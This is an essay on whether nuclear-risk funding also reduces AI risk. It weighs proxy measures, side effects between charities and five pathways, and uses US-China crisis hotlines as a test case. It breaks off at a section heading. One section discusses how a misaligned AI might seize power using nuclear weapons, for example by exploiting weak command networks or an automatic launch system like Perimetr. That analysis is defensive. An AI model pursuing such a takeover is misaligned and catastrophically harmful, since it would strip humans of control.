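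The critic is right that success on two goals is better evidence about a third than success on one. If each pair of goals has a correlation of 0.5, a project that only just makes the top 1% for one goal has about a 9% chance of being in the top 1% for another. If it only just makes the top 1% for two goals, its chance for a third is about 17%, which is a real improvement but still low. The argument from feedback is weaker, because feedback only corrects mistakes about things people measure. A charity that counts malaria deaths will find out if its nets don't work, but not if it is wrong about their effect on political stability.

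A funder can judge how well projects serve the second goal by estimating this directly or by looking at their measured success on the first goal. The funder should use whichever guide correlates more strongly with how well projects actually serve the second goal, or combine the two. Lewis describes this comparison in a note to his essay.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give a formula for the quality of an indirect measure:

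quality = r ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ true variance)

Here r is the true correlation between the two goals, "noise" is the error in measuring the first goal, and "true variance" is how much the projects really differ on it. For a direct estimate of the second goal, r is 1 and the noise is the error in that estimate. If we could measure the first goal perfectly and r were 0.5, that measurement would be a better guide to the second goal than a direct estimate only when the errors in the direct estimates had more than three times the variance of the real differences between projects. The errors would need about ten times the variance if r were 0.3, and ninety-nine times if r were 0.1.

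Selecting for an indirect measure can work better or worse than selecting for the goal itself, as a crop experiment shows. In *Efficiency of multi-trait, indirect, and trait-assisted genomic selection*, Fernandes, Dias and colleagues (2017) studied 453 lines of sorghum, a grass that farmers can grow for fuel. Breeders want lines with a high yield, but yield is expensive to measure and varies a lot for reasons other than a plant's genes. Height is easier to measure. The results imply that choosing lines by their growth over the whole season would be about 1.55 times as accurate as choosing them by measured yield, because growth is closely related to yield and much less noisy. Choosing them by height at 30 days would be only about 0.4 times as accurate. In one test, adding growth data to a genetic prediction of yield raised its accuracy from 0.40 to 0.60.

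Economists similarly use early results to predict later ones. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for doing this. A researcher might use one group of children, followed to age 18, to learn how test scores and enrolment at age 10 predict finishing school, then apply that relationship to a recent trial whose children are still 10. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method on nine development trials by hiding the long-term results and trying to predict them. The predictions underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, but their standard errors were about half as large as those of the actual long-term estimates.

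These methods work because someone has already observed both the indirect measure and the final outcome. Tripuraneni and colleagues used 307 past experiments from an online recommendation system. No one has a similar record of AI catastrophes, averted or not, to show how well success on nuclear risk predicts success on AI risk. Without observed outcomes, direct estimates are poor, but r is also guesswork. An advocate who rejects direct estimates for this reason can't ignore the same problem with r.

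A funder can at least check how noisy the direct estimates are. If two independent teams rate the same projects for their effect on AI risk, the accuracy of each team's ratings is roughly the square root of the correlation between them. Ratings that correlate at 0.25 have an accuracy of about 0.5, so they predict the effect on AI risk about as well as a perfect measure of the first goal would when r is 0.5. If the teams make the same mistakes, their ratings will look more accurate than they are.

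The correlation may also break down when people pursue the indirect measure for its own sake. Shulman (2013), in *What proxies to use for flow-through effects?*, gave this warning about measures that might stand in for a project's long-run effects. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates the problem with a world whose value is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y be no more than 20. The best possible total is about 6.64, with equal amounts of each. Someone who can measure only happiness, and maximizes it, ends up with a total of about 4.25 and no beauty. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each.

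An indirect measure can be worth using even when it leaves out something important. In this example, it would be better to find out about beauty if doing so used up less than about 2.4 units of value. Otherwise, it would be better to accept the loss. The danger is greatest for a project that ranked first on the first goal through the kind of trade-off Lewis describes.

### Side effects and the gaps between charities

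Brian Tomasik (2014) offers a different defence of projects with mixed benefits. In *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness*, he argues that side effects narrow the differences between charities, because a charity that is ten times as good as another on its main measure is unlikely to be ten times as good in every other respect. In his example, charity A does 1,000 units of good per dollar on the main measure and charity B does 1. On three other measures, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 147.

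People also move between causes. Tomasik reasons that if 5% of those who join a seemingly useless cause go on to a valuable one, recruiting for the first should be about 5% as good as recruiting for the second. He adds that people can also move the other way, which can do harm. He suspects that many charities differ in effectiveness by a factor of at most 10 to 100, and those within one field by a factor of less than about 5.

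In a 2014 reply, *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude*, a blogger called Ben questions whether side effects are separate from the main effect. If handing out twice as many bednets also produces twice as much extra schooling, a charity that is 1,000 times better at distributing nets is 1,000 times better overall. Tomasik answered that some side effects, such as training staff and cultivating donors, don't differ nearly that much between health charities. They disagree about how much of a charity's total effect grows in proportion to its main effect, which could be settled only case by case.

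If Tomasik is right, a funder should give a nuclear project some credit for its effects on AI risk. But his argument gives little support to the claim that the project is close to the best way to reduce AI risk. In his own example, charity B rises from 0.1% of what A achieves to about 0.7%. A project that reduced AI risk 5% as much as the best specialist project would deserve credit for that 5%, but it would still be a poor use of money set aside for AI risk. A fair comparison must also count the specialist project's side effects.

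Smaller gaps between projects make a wrong choice matter less, but they don't make the project someone already favoured more likely to come first. Side effects unrelated to a project's main effect can change the ranking, so the project that is best on the main measure is less likely to be best overall.

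## How nuclear work is said to reduce AI risk, and what supports each claim

If side effects count for something, as Tomasik argues, the credit a nuclear project deserves for reducing AI risk depends on how it would do so. Supporters of nuclear work have described five pathways: preventing a war that would leave the world worse at handling AI, training people for AI policy, drawing lessons from nuclear history, limiting the use of AI in nuclear command, and making nuclear weapons harder for a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) to exploit. These pathways favour different projects, so evidence for one is not evidence for nuclear work in general.

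### Preventing a war that would change how AI develops

In February 2024 Vasco Grilo, an effective altruist who estimates the size of global risks, advised donors who want to prevent human extinction to fund work on AI instead of nuclear weapons. He put the yearly chance of extinction at about 6 in a trillion from nuclear war and 1 in 100,000 from AI, which is 1.7 million times higher. He also estimated that the world spends about 35 times as much on nuclear risk as on AI risk.

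Grilo's nuclear figure combined the record of past wars with a chain of three estimates: a 1.3% annual chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.2% chance that the world then grows too little food, and a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage causes human extinction. Readers criticized the last estimate, which Grilo had based on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. One reader thought that lifespan irrelevant to a starving species. Another argued that a low estimate from one model isn't conclusive, because the model may be wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the true risk is at least 1 in 100,000, the average over all the possibilities is at least 1 in a million. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* lists Grilo's estimate beside ten others. Most are over a million times higher, though some count other permanent disasters as well as extinction.

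The researcher Carl Shulman agreed with Grilo that nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone, but thought he had left out most of the danger. Shulman's argument runs in steps:

1. A war with Russia destroys most of the economies of the NATO countries, along with their supply of computer chips.
2. China dominates the world that remains, just as powerful AI is arriving.
3. A dictator uses that AI to make one set of values permanent, an outcome known as lock-in.

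If this is right, preventing the war also makes one kind of AI catastrophe less likely. MacAskill similarly suggested in an interview that the most important long-run effect of a nuclear war might be on the values of the civilisation that recovers from it. Shulman also expected an all-out war to release secret stocks of biological weapons, and Grilo asked for evidence of this. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, had pointed out that the Soviet Union developed pandemic weapons for such a war. But that would be a reason to credit nuclear work with reducing biological risk, not AI risk.

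Grilo's main reply was that it would be a surprising and suspicious convergence if the best projects for addressing the direct effects of nuclear war were also the best for addressing its indirect effects. He noted that grantmakers aligned with effective altruism had directed $15.3 million to nuclear risk, mostly to limit a war's immediate damage, including famine, and not to prevent permanent dictatorship. Someone who feared dictatorship could study it directly, look for ways to strengthen democracy in China, or find out how a small AI disaster would affect how people later handle AI. He also thought there was too little research on whether it matters which country develops powerful AI first, and on how likely lock-in is. He would not have been surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to lock-in through AI this century were below 1 in 100 million.

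Shulman thought lock-in far more likely than that if China led in AI, but he never claimed that nuclear work was the best way to prevent it. At the margin, he favoured giving nuclear work that made no use of AI less than 1% of what he would give to work on AI risk, because he thought AI risks were larger, nearer, more neglected and easier to reduce. Recent progress in AI tended to lower that share further. He believed that exceptional nuclear projects could greatly help future generations but were extremely scarce. Any such project would also save enough lives now for a funder who valued them to justify most of its cost without mentioning AI.

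Shulman therefore defended the claim that rare projects have a substantial effect, while Grilo disputed that ordinary nuclear projects would be best for indirect effects, so both can be right. Grilo's scepticism deserves some extra weight because he worked as a contractor for ALLFED and was in effect advising these donors not to fund its plans for feeding people after a nuclear war.

The size of the benefit depends on a difference that nobody has measured:

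reduction in AI risk = reduction in the chance of war × (chance of an AI catastrophe after a war − chance without a war)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of nuclear war before powerful AI arrives, and that a war would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 20%. A project that cut the chance of war from 10% to 9.9% would then reduce AI risk by 0.01 percentage points. An AI project that directly cut AI risk by about one part in a thousand would achieve as much.

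Some published guesses imply a far smaller benefit. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20–50%, and the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) at around 1 in 10,000. In its profile, it also judges that knock-on effects are no more likely than direct ones to cause such a catastrophe. On these figures, a war's knock-on effects would add at most about 1 in 4,000 to the chance of an existential catastrophe, 400 times less than in the illustration. Yet a comment on *Nuclear weapons safety and security*, a career review, quotes another version of the same profile that put the indirect risk at about ten times the direct risk. 80,000 Hours has published both views, so the evidence for either must be thin.

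Even the direction of the effect is in doubt, because a war might slow AI down. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a conflict over Taiwan would almost certainly slow AI by cutting off computing power. It cites one forecast that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, and a bleaker one that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. It is also unclear which country would end up ahead in AI, since China depends on Taiwanese chips too. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* presents a scenario in which a world war leaves China first in AI by 2030. One reader replied that a collapse in trade and attacks on power grids would set back both countries.

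A delay could reduce AI risk if people used the time well. 80,000 Hours suggests that survivors of a nuclear war might be more careful, and that slower technological progress might make new threats easier to deal with. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, instead expects that most technology would survive, and that the remaining powers would be more fearful and hostile and would rush to build powerful AI with less care. The essay on Taiwan raises a similar danger. If leaders recognise the military importance of AI during a war, they may attack one another's data centres and start secret crash programmes, leaving little room for safety research.

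Cotton-Barratt's account seems more plausible, but doubt about whether a nuclear war would raise or lower AI risk still shrinks the expected benefit of preventing one. If there is a 60% chance that a war would raise the risk of an AI catastrophe by ten percentage points and a 40% chance that it would lower it by ten, the average effect is an increase of two points. The nuclear project is then worth a fifth as much for AI risk as it would be if the harmful effect were certain.

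This pathway should also change which nuclear projects a funder supports. Aird points out in *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* that ten detonations over cities could upset world politics without coming close to causing extinction. A funder who cares about AI should therefore worry more about limited wars between great powers and less about the most extreme global famines. A conventional war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of chips, so the best project of this kind might aim to prevent the war itself rather than its escalation to nuclear war.

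### Training people and building credibility

Some researchers might reach AI policy by working on nuclear weapons first. Aldred (2022), in *Nuclear Risk Overview*, made this case while recruiting for the nuclear stream of a summer research fellowship in Cambridge. Few organisations then had openings for junior researchers in long-term AI governance, and the field was so new that beginners struggled to do anything useful. Nuclear risk had clearer questions and little competition. Among people concerned with threats to human survival, Aldred counted about 12 full-time-equivalent workers on nuclear risk, two-thirds of them at ALLFED. A fellow could do useful nuclear research, learn how treaties and governments work, and then move to AI.

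Aldred knew of Lewis's essay and took a precaution against motivated reasoning. He chose the goals that seemed most relevant to a summer fellow, such as building skills, meeting people and testing one's fit for research, before noting how nuclear work would help or fall short on each. This made it harder to pick only the goals that nuclear work serves well. He found that fellows would not acquire the knowledge or the contacts most useful for AI governance, so he offered them a place in a seminar on the subject to reduce both gaps.

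Aldred took no such precaution when choosing what to compare the fellowship with. He compared it with an unrelated summer internship, during which the student would read about AI governance in their spare time. He did not compare it with work on cybersecurity, international relations, technology policy, present-day AI issues or even climate policy, though he acknowledged in a footnote that these might be better training. Aird worried even more about this kind of omission than about overrating what nuclear work does for other causes.

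Aird also replied to Aldred directly, agreeing that a nuclear project would be the best next step for some people who hope to work on AI governance, but saying that many routes were more direct and that some were open to beginners. He advised applying for both kinds of post, since applying is quick and people judge their own fit badly. Aldred likewise didn't want to divert anyone who could already get a job in AI governance. Their disagreement is small, and neither claims that nuclear work is generally the best training for AI policy.

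The shortage of direct routes may also have eased since 2022. Aldred quoted 80,000 Hours on the shortage, and the organization's website now has a separate section for AI careers.

Aldred's argument that nuclear work builds credibility relied on one unnamed person who knew the Washington policy world. That person said it is relatively easy to reach the forefront of nuclear policy, and that officials took the overlap between nuclear weapons and AI more seriously than warnings about misaligned AI. Officials might therefore listen to a nuclear expert on AI when they would not listen to an AI safety researcher. But this is only an impression, and officials' attitudes to AI may have changed since then. Aird wondered whether effective altruists had already damaged their credibility with national security experts by making alarming statements about nuclear war. He was also wary of using nuclear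 work to attract people to the movement, because they might feel misled if they learned that recruitment was its main purpose.

There is at least one apparent success. Grilo thought nearly all the nuclear grants he reviewed were poor value compared with AI grants, but he made an exception for one to a researcher named Will, apparently Aldred himself, which he believed had helped him move into AI strategy. One case chosen because it turned out well can't show how often this happens, or what the researcher would have done without the grant.

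More recent sources describe a demand for people who understand both subjects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 discussion among more than 60 people from government, industry, research and philanthropy. Participants said policymakers often don't understand what AI models can do, while AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations or decisions in a crisis. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, also urged the two groups of experts to start talking to each other.

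These statements support training people to handle AI in nuclear weapons systems. They give less reason to think that a nuclear specialist will be good at other AI work, such as regulating companies that train AI models. Longview Philanthropy's nuclear fund also pays for training, which Longview says prepares technically skilled people for the government posts where nuclear policy is made. If the training succeeds, many of them will presumably stay in nuclear policy. People also move from AI to nuclear work. Matthew Gentzel, one of the fund's two managers, previously worked on policy at OpenAI and on a US national commission on AI. A funder who counts the people nuclear work sends to AI should also subtract the people it draws away from AI.

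### Learning from nuclear history

AI governance has little history, so researchers look for lessons in how governments handled an earlier dangerous technology. Aird cites arms races, nuclear treaties and the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. These lessons can reduce AI risk only if researchers find out why governments' efforts succeeded or failed, the same causes apply to AI, and decision-makers act on the findings.

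People who think about AI do draw on nuclear ideas. *Lessons from the Cold War* describes a proposal, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction, to deter states from seeking sole dominance in AI by the threat that rivals would sabotage their AI projects. The essay accepts that deterrence theory and the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading hold useful lessons for advanced AI.

It is harder to establish whether these lessons are the right ones. Participants in the discussion organised by the Federation of American Scientists found the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons informative but incomplete. Both technologies could cause a catastrophe, have civilian and military uses, and have led governments to restrict exports of key equipment. But governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas private companies lead AI development. The dangers of nuclear weapons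 are also better understood. Participants doubted that AI could have a full equivalent of the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but thought smaller agreements and voluntary commitments were possible.

In a paper for the participants, Ankit Panda, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, explains why the computing power needed for advanced AI is unlike the material needed for a bomb, although people often compare the two. Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, and inspectors can use physics to calculate roughly how much of each is dangerous. No such calculation exists for computing power, because what an AI system can do also depends on its data, its design and how its developers trained it.

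Panda's history also suggests a problem for the proposal to deter states by threatening sabotage. In 1949 American aircraft picked up radioactive traces from the first Soviet nuclear test, but analysts disagreed about their cause, and President Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A breakthrough in AI might leave no such traces. If rivals can't tell when a state is close to dominance, they won't know when to carry out their threat, and might carry it out by mistake.

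A speaker quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* objects more broadly that calls to regulate AI like nuclear weapons misunderstand both technologies, because the underlying power of a nuclear weapon doesn't keep evolving. This is a good reason not to copy nuclear institutions, but some of Panda's lessons don't depend on the technology. For example, he attributes dangerous moments such as the Cuban Missile Crisis partly to poor communication, misperception and bad incentives within organisations, and concludes that making AI systems safe will also require a good safety culture in the organisations that use them.

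It is also doubtful that good research changes decisions. Cotton-Barratt hopes to reduce the danger of war during rapid AI progress partly by giving leaders better analysis. A reader replied that in pandemics, trying to change what people know and believe has had negligible effects compared with practical help. Cotton-Barratt answered that the pandemic studies concerned the general public, while his plan required persuading only a few decision-makers, who are probably more open to argument. His answer is reasonable, but the audience for AI policy now includes company executives as well as officials.

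The prospect of learning lessons for AI gives little support to most present-day nuclear projects. Historians can study the Baruch Plan whether or not anyone funds new work on missiles, and a project that prevents a nuclear war may produce no research. Aird thinks a study whose main purpose is to draw lessons for AI should be written with that purpose in mind, and funders might then count it as an AI grant. He treats such lessons as a possible secondary benefit of other nuclear research.

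### Limiting AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command consists of the people, procedures and networks that detect an attack, advise leaders and send orders to the forces. AI used in nuclear command could cause a war by raising a false alarm, giving bad advice or leaving leaders too little time to think. Limiting its use there and testing it better could make such a war less likely.

This pathway has the most organised support. In a declaration reported by Angry Planet, a group of Nobel laureates called on all nuclear states to ensure human control of nuclear command and to give leaders more time to judge whether their information is reliable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) describes a larger programme on AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Participants at a workshop in April 2025 concluded that no existing framework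 credibly certifies AI for military systems, let alone nuclear ones. The institute is now using money from Longview Philanthropy to set up four working groups, on competition between states, views from around the world, technical trends in AI, and norms.

The Federation of American Scientists sets out five policy options:

- keep humans in control of launch decisions and strictly limit AI that advises them;
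- create tests designed for nuclear uses of AI;
- begin with safer uses, such as maintenance, and stop AI from gradually spreading into riskier ones;
- set up regular exchanges between AI developers, officials, military operators and outside experts;
- build norms and trust step by step, without waiting for one comprehensive institution.

These options rest on expert judgement, since no one has observed a nuclear war caused by AI. The experts agree that the danger varies greatly with how AI is used. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who wrote another paper for the participants, thinks AI could help maintain weapons and manage supplies at little risk. He expects the risk of false alarms from AI in early warning to be modest compared with the risk from today's partly automated systems. Using AI to advise a president on whether to launch is much more dangerous. Several participants were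 also concerned about speed, and one noted that delays in responding to a crisis can help calm it. A blanket ban on AI in nuclear command could therefore prevent some accidents but also block uses that would make accidents less likely.

If the right limits do reduce the chance of nuclear war, they mostly prevent one scenario that is both a nuclear risk and an AI risk, a nuclear war caused by AI. They may do little about an AI that escapes its developers' control by other means, a pandemic that someone designs with AI, or a dictator who uses AI to hold power. If nuclear wars caused by AI made up 5% of the total risk of an AI catastrophe, perfect limits would reduce AI risk by at most 5%, and limits that prevented half of those wars would reduce it by 2.5%.

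Even this may be generous, because not every such war would be an AI catastrophe in the sense used here. A misaligned AI that deliberately launched missiles would clearly count, but a false alarm from software that combines radar and infrared data would look more like earlier nuclear accidents. A funder who counts such a war as an AI catastrophe also has to avoid counting the same lives twice.

Better ways to test AI, regular contact between developers and governments, and a habit of reporting incidents might also help to control AI in other fields. But the Federation of American Scientists itself warns against assuming that general methods of checking AI will work for nuclear uses, where reliability has to be much higher. We should be equally cautious about assuming that nuclear methods will work elsewhere. Officials who secretly test a specialised system that is cut off from the internet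 may learn little about a general-purpose model that millions of people use.

The organisations that fund and do this work mostly describe its purpose in nuclear terms. The Institute for Security and Technology aims to avoid crises and preserve stable deterrence among nuclear states, and Longview Philanthropy's nuclear fund has a similar focus. An advocate who says the same grants reduce the risk of losing control of AI needs a further argument.

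Cotton-Barratt argues that rapid progress in AI could itself make nuclear war more likely, which is a reason to value this area more highly. For example, a state that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power through AI might attack first. The rival might prefer to promise restraint, but nothing could force it to keep that promise later. He isn't sure whether such a war, misaligned AI or permanent dictatorship is the greatest danger associated with AI.

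Cotton-Barratt's argument is a reason to treat AI-driven war as more important, but it doesn't show that limits on nuclear command are the best response. Even if humans fully controlled the arsenal, a president could still decide to attack first. His proposals include agreements to share the power that AI brings and AI tools for arms inspections. An agreement to share power might reduce both the temptation to start a war and the pressure to rush AI development. If so, it would be a promising joint project, though closer to AI policy than to traditional nuclear work.

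### Keeping nuclear weapons from a misaligned AI

An AI that wanted to take power from humans might use nuclear weapons to destroy its opponents or threaten them. Making the weapons harder to seize or trigger would remove one of its options. Aird raises this possibility but says he has hardly thought about it and doesn't know whether it deserves attention.

Aird points out that stopping a misaligned AI from using nuclear weapons would call for unusual nuclear work. Much of arms control and diplomacy aims to make leaders less willing to use their weapons, which would be almost useless against an AI that bypassed the leaders. It might help to change the size and structure of nuclear forces so that nobody could easily detonate many weapons over cities. Even then, Aird thinks it may be better to prevent the misalignment through technical AI safety research, or to protect against other tools the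 AI could use, such as biological weapons and hacking. Closing off one tool achieves little if another would work as well. He thinks nuclear measures might have a place as one of several layers of defence, once funders have more money and have already paid for the better options.

Recent writing focuses on a related threat, in which one state uses AI to defeat another's nuclear forces. An article in Lawfare argues that the most important strategic question is whether advanced AI breaks nuclear deterrence, for instance by disabling a rival's arsenal. Deterrence depends on a state's ability to retaliate after an attack, known as second-strike capability.

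Winter-Levy and Lalwani told Rodriguez that AI is unlikely to remove a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An attacker would have to find every submarine in a noisy ocean at the same moment, and a single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker could not test the plan beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, jamming and faster-moving launchers. They considered a cyberattack on command networks the most plausible way for AI to prevent retaliation.

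Their reassurance applies only partly to a misaligned AI. A state planning a first strike has to disable nearly all of its rival's weapons, but a misaligned AI might need only to launch a few, or to convince a government that an attack had begun. Decoys and hidden submarines would not stop it from doing either. Securing command networks would help against both threats, so the weakness of those networks is the strongest point for this pathway.

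Winter-Levy and Lalwani see nuclear deterrence as the main limit on what a state could gain by winning a race to advanced AI, since even a state far ahead in AI could not simply impose its will on a rival able to retaliate. Their work also suggests that protecting states' ability to retaliate might make the race less intense and give developers more time for safety. But states already have strong reasons to protect their arsenals, as Lalwani noted, so a charitable grant may add little.

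Protecting deterrence can also conflict with keeping weapons away from a misaligned AI. Large, dispersed forces that are ready to fire are hard for a rival to destroy, but they give a misaligned AI more to exploit. Long describes an extreme case, the Soviet system Perimetr. Once activated, it would allow a nuclear launch under certain conditions without a further decision by the leadership. A government that fears AI-enabled attacks on its leaders might want a similar system. This could deter its rivals, but a misaligned AI could also trigger it. Before choosing between such measures, a funder has to decide whether an attack by a rival or misuse by a misaligned AI is the greater danger.

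None of the people discussed here claims that nuclear work in general is near-best for reducing AI risk, either by rank or by the amount of good it does. The table gives their strongest claim for each pathway.

| Pathway | Strength of the claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing nuclear war | A substantial effect on the long-term future, but only from rare, exceptional projects | Scenarios and personal estimates; people disagree even about the direction of the effect |
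| Training and credibility | A substantial benefit for some beginners who can't yet get work in AI governance | A list of points for and against, one unnamed source's impression and one apparent success |
| Lessons from history | Some help, mostly from research written with AI in mind | Historical comparison and expert discussion |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | A substantial reduction in the chance of a nuclear war caused by AI; possibly some help with other AI risks | Expert judgement from workshops and papers |
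| Keeping weapons from a misaligned AI | Possibly some help, as one layer of defence | Speculative argument, plus analysis of the related threat from states that use AI |

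## What evidence to require before crediting a second benefit

Scenarios, impressions and expert opinion make up most of the case for all five pathways, and a funder still has to decide how much credit they deserve. Six checks can help:

1. Write the pathway as separate steps and give each a probability.
2. Compare the project with the best direct way of getting the same benefit, as well as with doing nothing.
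3. Ask what would change in the project if the second benefit were its main aim.
4. Ask specialists in the second field, with no stake in the project, to judge it.
5. Search as hard for harms to the second goal as for benefits.
6. Write down in advance a result that would count against the claim.

Crisis hotlines between the United States and China are a good case for testing these requirements. One researcher has studied hotlines as a protection against nuclear war and also proposed one for AI, and the two governments have since taken up the idea.

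### Hotlines between Washington and Beijing

Christian Ruhl manages the global catastrophic risks fund at Founders Pledge, which advises donors. When he first studied hotlines, he did not recommend building more because the most dangerous pairs of rivals already had them, there was little evidence that they work, and Beijing often failed to answer. He thought donors should first pay to find out why, and perhaps later help make the existing hotlines strong enough to survive a war.

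The proposal for AI came next. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagined an American drone malfunctioning in the South China Sea, and an AI system in a third country starting to amass money on stock markets and probe critical infrastructure. In either case, Washington and Beijing might have to talk within minutes. They could set up a dedicated line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing lines.

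Crisis hotlines have a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first one in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the Six Day War of 1967, about 86% of the messages on it were attempts to manage the crisis and about 5% were threats. But in 1983, when Soviet leaders mistook a NATO exercise for preparations to attack, neither side is known to have used the hotline. The following year, the Soviets reportedly used it to warn that a missile launched by mistake was flying towards Hamburg, though historians have little evidence about the episode.

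The United States and China opened a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a military one in 2008. Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American calls in 2001, after a US spy plane made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. The military line worked in 2020, when, according to Ruhl, the top American general reportedly used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that no surprise attack was coming. Chinese officials ignored the lines again in 2023, when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States.

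In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, released on 11 November, gave no start date for the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A few days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. The AI agreement Bessent announced afterwards was a different one, that humans should always take part in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI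 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

### Write the pathway as steps with probabilities

The claim that better communication between great powers reduces AI risk sounds reasonable but is hard to test. If an advocate writes out the steps from better communication to lower risk, a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the rest. The claim fails this check if its advocate can describe the project and its benefit but not the events in between, or won't estimate even roughly how likely those events are.

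A chain for an AI-incident line might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The governments establish a line | 0.3 |
| A relevant AI incident occurs | 0.2 |
| One side uses the line and the other answers | 0.3 |
| The call changes the outcome | 0.2 |

Multiplying these gives 0.0036, or 0.36%, which is about one chance in 280 that the line will be built and make a difference.

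People can check written estimates against facts. The 0.3 for an answered call is close to the record of the Chinese lines, which worked in one of the three crises described above. Three cases that happened to become public are a poor sample, but better than nothing. The 0.3 for establishing a line looks too low after the September agreement. Raising it to 0.8 brings the total to 0.96%.

The chain also stops too early. A call might change the outcome by preventing a diplomatic quarrel, which is worth something but is not the same as preventing an AI catastrophe. If one in fifty of the incidents that a call improved would otherwise have become a catastrophe, the original 0.36% falls to 0.0072%, or about 1 in 14,000. Advocates often leave out this last step because the step before it already sounds like success.

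Long chains can also make a benefit look smaller than it is. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded, and people often estimate each step on its own. Suppose that relations between the two countries are equally likely to be good or bad. In good times, the chance of establishing a line is 55% and the chance of an answer is 50%. In bad times, these chances are 5% and 10%. Each averages 30%, but the chance of both is 14%, not the 9% from multiplying the averages. Using 14% raises the estimate for the whole chain from 0.36% to 0.56%.

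The error can go the other way too. AI incidents may be more likely to cause trouble when relations are bad, which is also when nobody answers. If the chance of a relevant incident is 0.1 in good times and 0.3 in bad times, it still averages 0.2, but the probability of the whole chain falls to 0.29%. So an advocate can't scale the estimate up just because the steps are correlated, since whether it should rise or fall depends on which steps go together.

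A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same benefit. Ruhl hopes that an AI line would help build a shared habit of answering calls, and suggests that the agreement behind it could require each country to give notice of major AI training runs. If two other routes were each as likely to help as the first, the total chance would be about 1.1%.

Finally, the answer can depend on how many steps someone divides the chain into. Few people feel confident enough to give a step a 98% chance, so a sceptic who splits one likely event into five parts and gives each 80% will estimate its probability at only 33%. It helps to estimate the overall probability directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two estimates are far apart.

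### Compare it with the best direct route

Money spent on a project could have bought something else, and the project's benefit for AI risk might have arrived without it. An advocate who only lists what the project would achieve addresses neither possibility, and a project can look valuable when compared only with doing nothing.

The comparison with doing nothing is easy to get wrong. A grant deserves credit only for the change it makes. If the governments had a 28% chance of establishing a line anyway, and a grant for talks between experts raised this to 30%, the grant accounts for two percentage points. Multiplying this by the other steps in the chain gives 0.024%, one-fifteenth of the original figure. Now that the two governments have agreed to set up a channel, a donor can do even less to affect whether it exists, but perhaps more to affect whether it works. Ruhl's essay and the expert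 meetings of those years may have contributed to the agreement, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

The notes to *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* contain two useful questions for comparing a project with others. Is what the project promotes really among the most important things for the second goal? If so, why not promote it directly? Lewis puts these questions to people who say that animal charities help the far future by spreading concern for other species, or that cryonics helps by making people care more about the future.

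A hotline helps two governments understand each other during an AI incident. That understanding matters only for incidents that spread across borders or that one side might mistake for an attack. A hotline does little when nobody notices that an AI system is misbehaving, or when a company notices and tells no one.

Even if such incidents are important, there are other ways to prevent misunderstanding. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks if they are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides. A reader of Ruhl's earlier study also preferred contacts between many mid-level officials. The reader argued that when leaders are publicly refusing to speak to each other, using a hotline would undermine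 the gesture, but officials who know one another can still explain what their leaders meant. A private donor can also organise meetings more easily than a government phone line.

A donor could also try to prevent the incidents. In the invented chain, a hotline that already exists is used and answered in 30% of relevant incidents and changes the outcome in 20% of those, so it improves the outcome in 6% of incidents. Better testing of AI models would therefore do more good than a hotline if it prevented more than 6% of the same incidents and cost no more. We don't know whether any testing project achieves this, but an advocate who says hotlines are near-best for AI risk has to find out.

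### Ask what would change if the second goal came first

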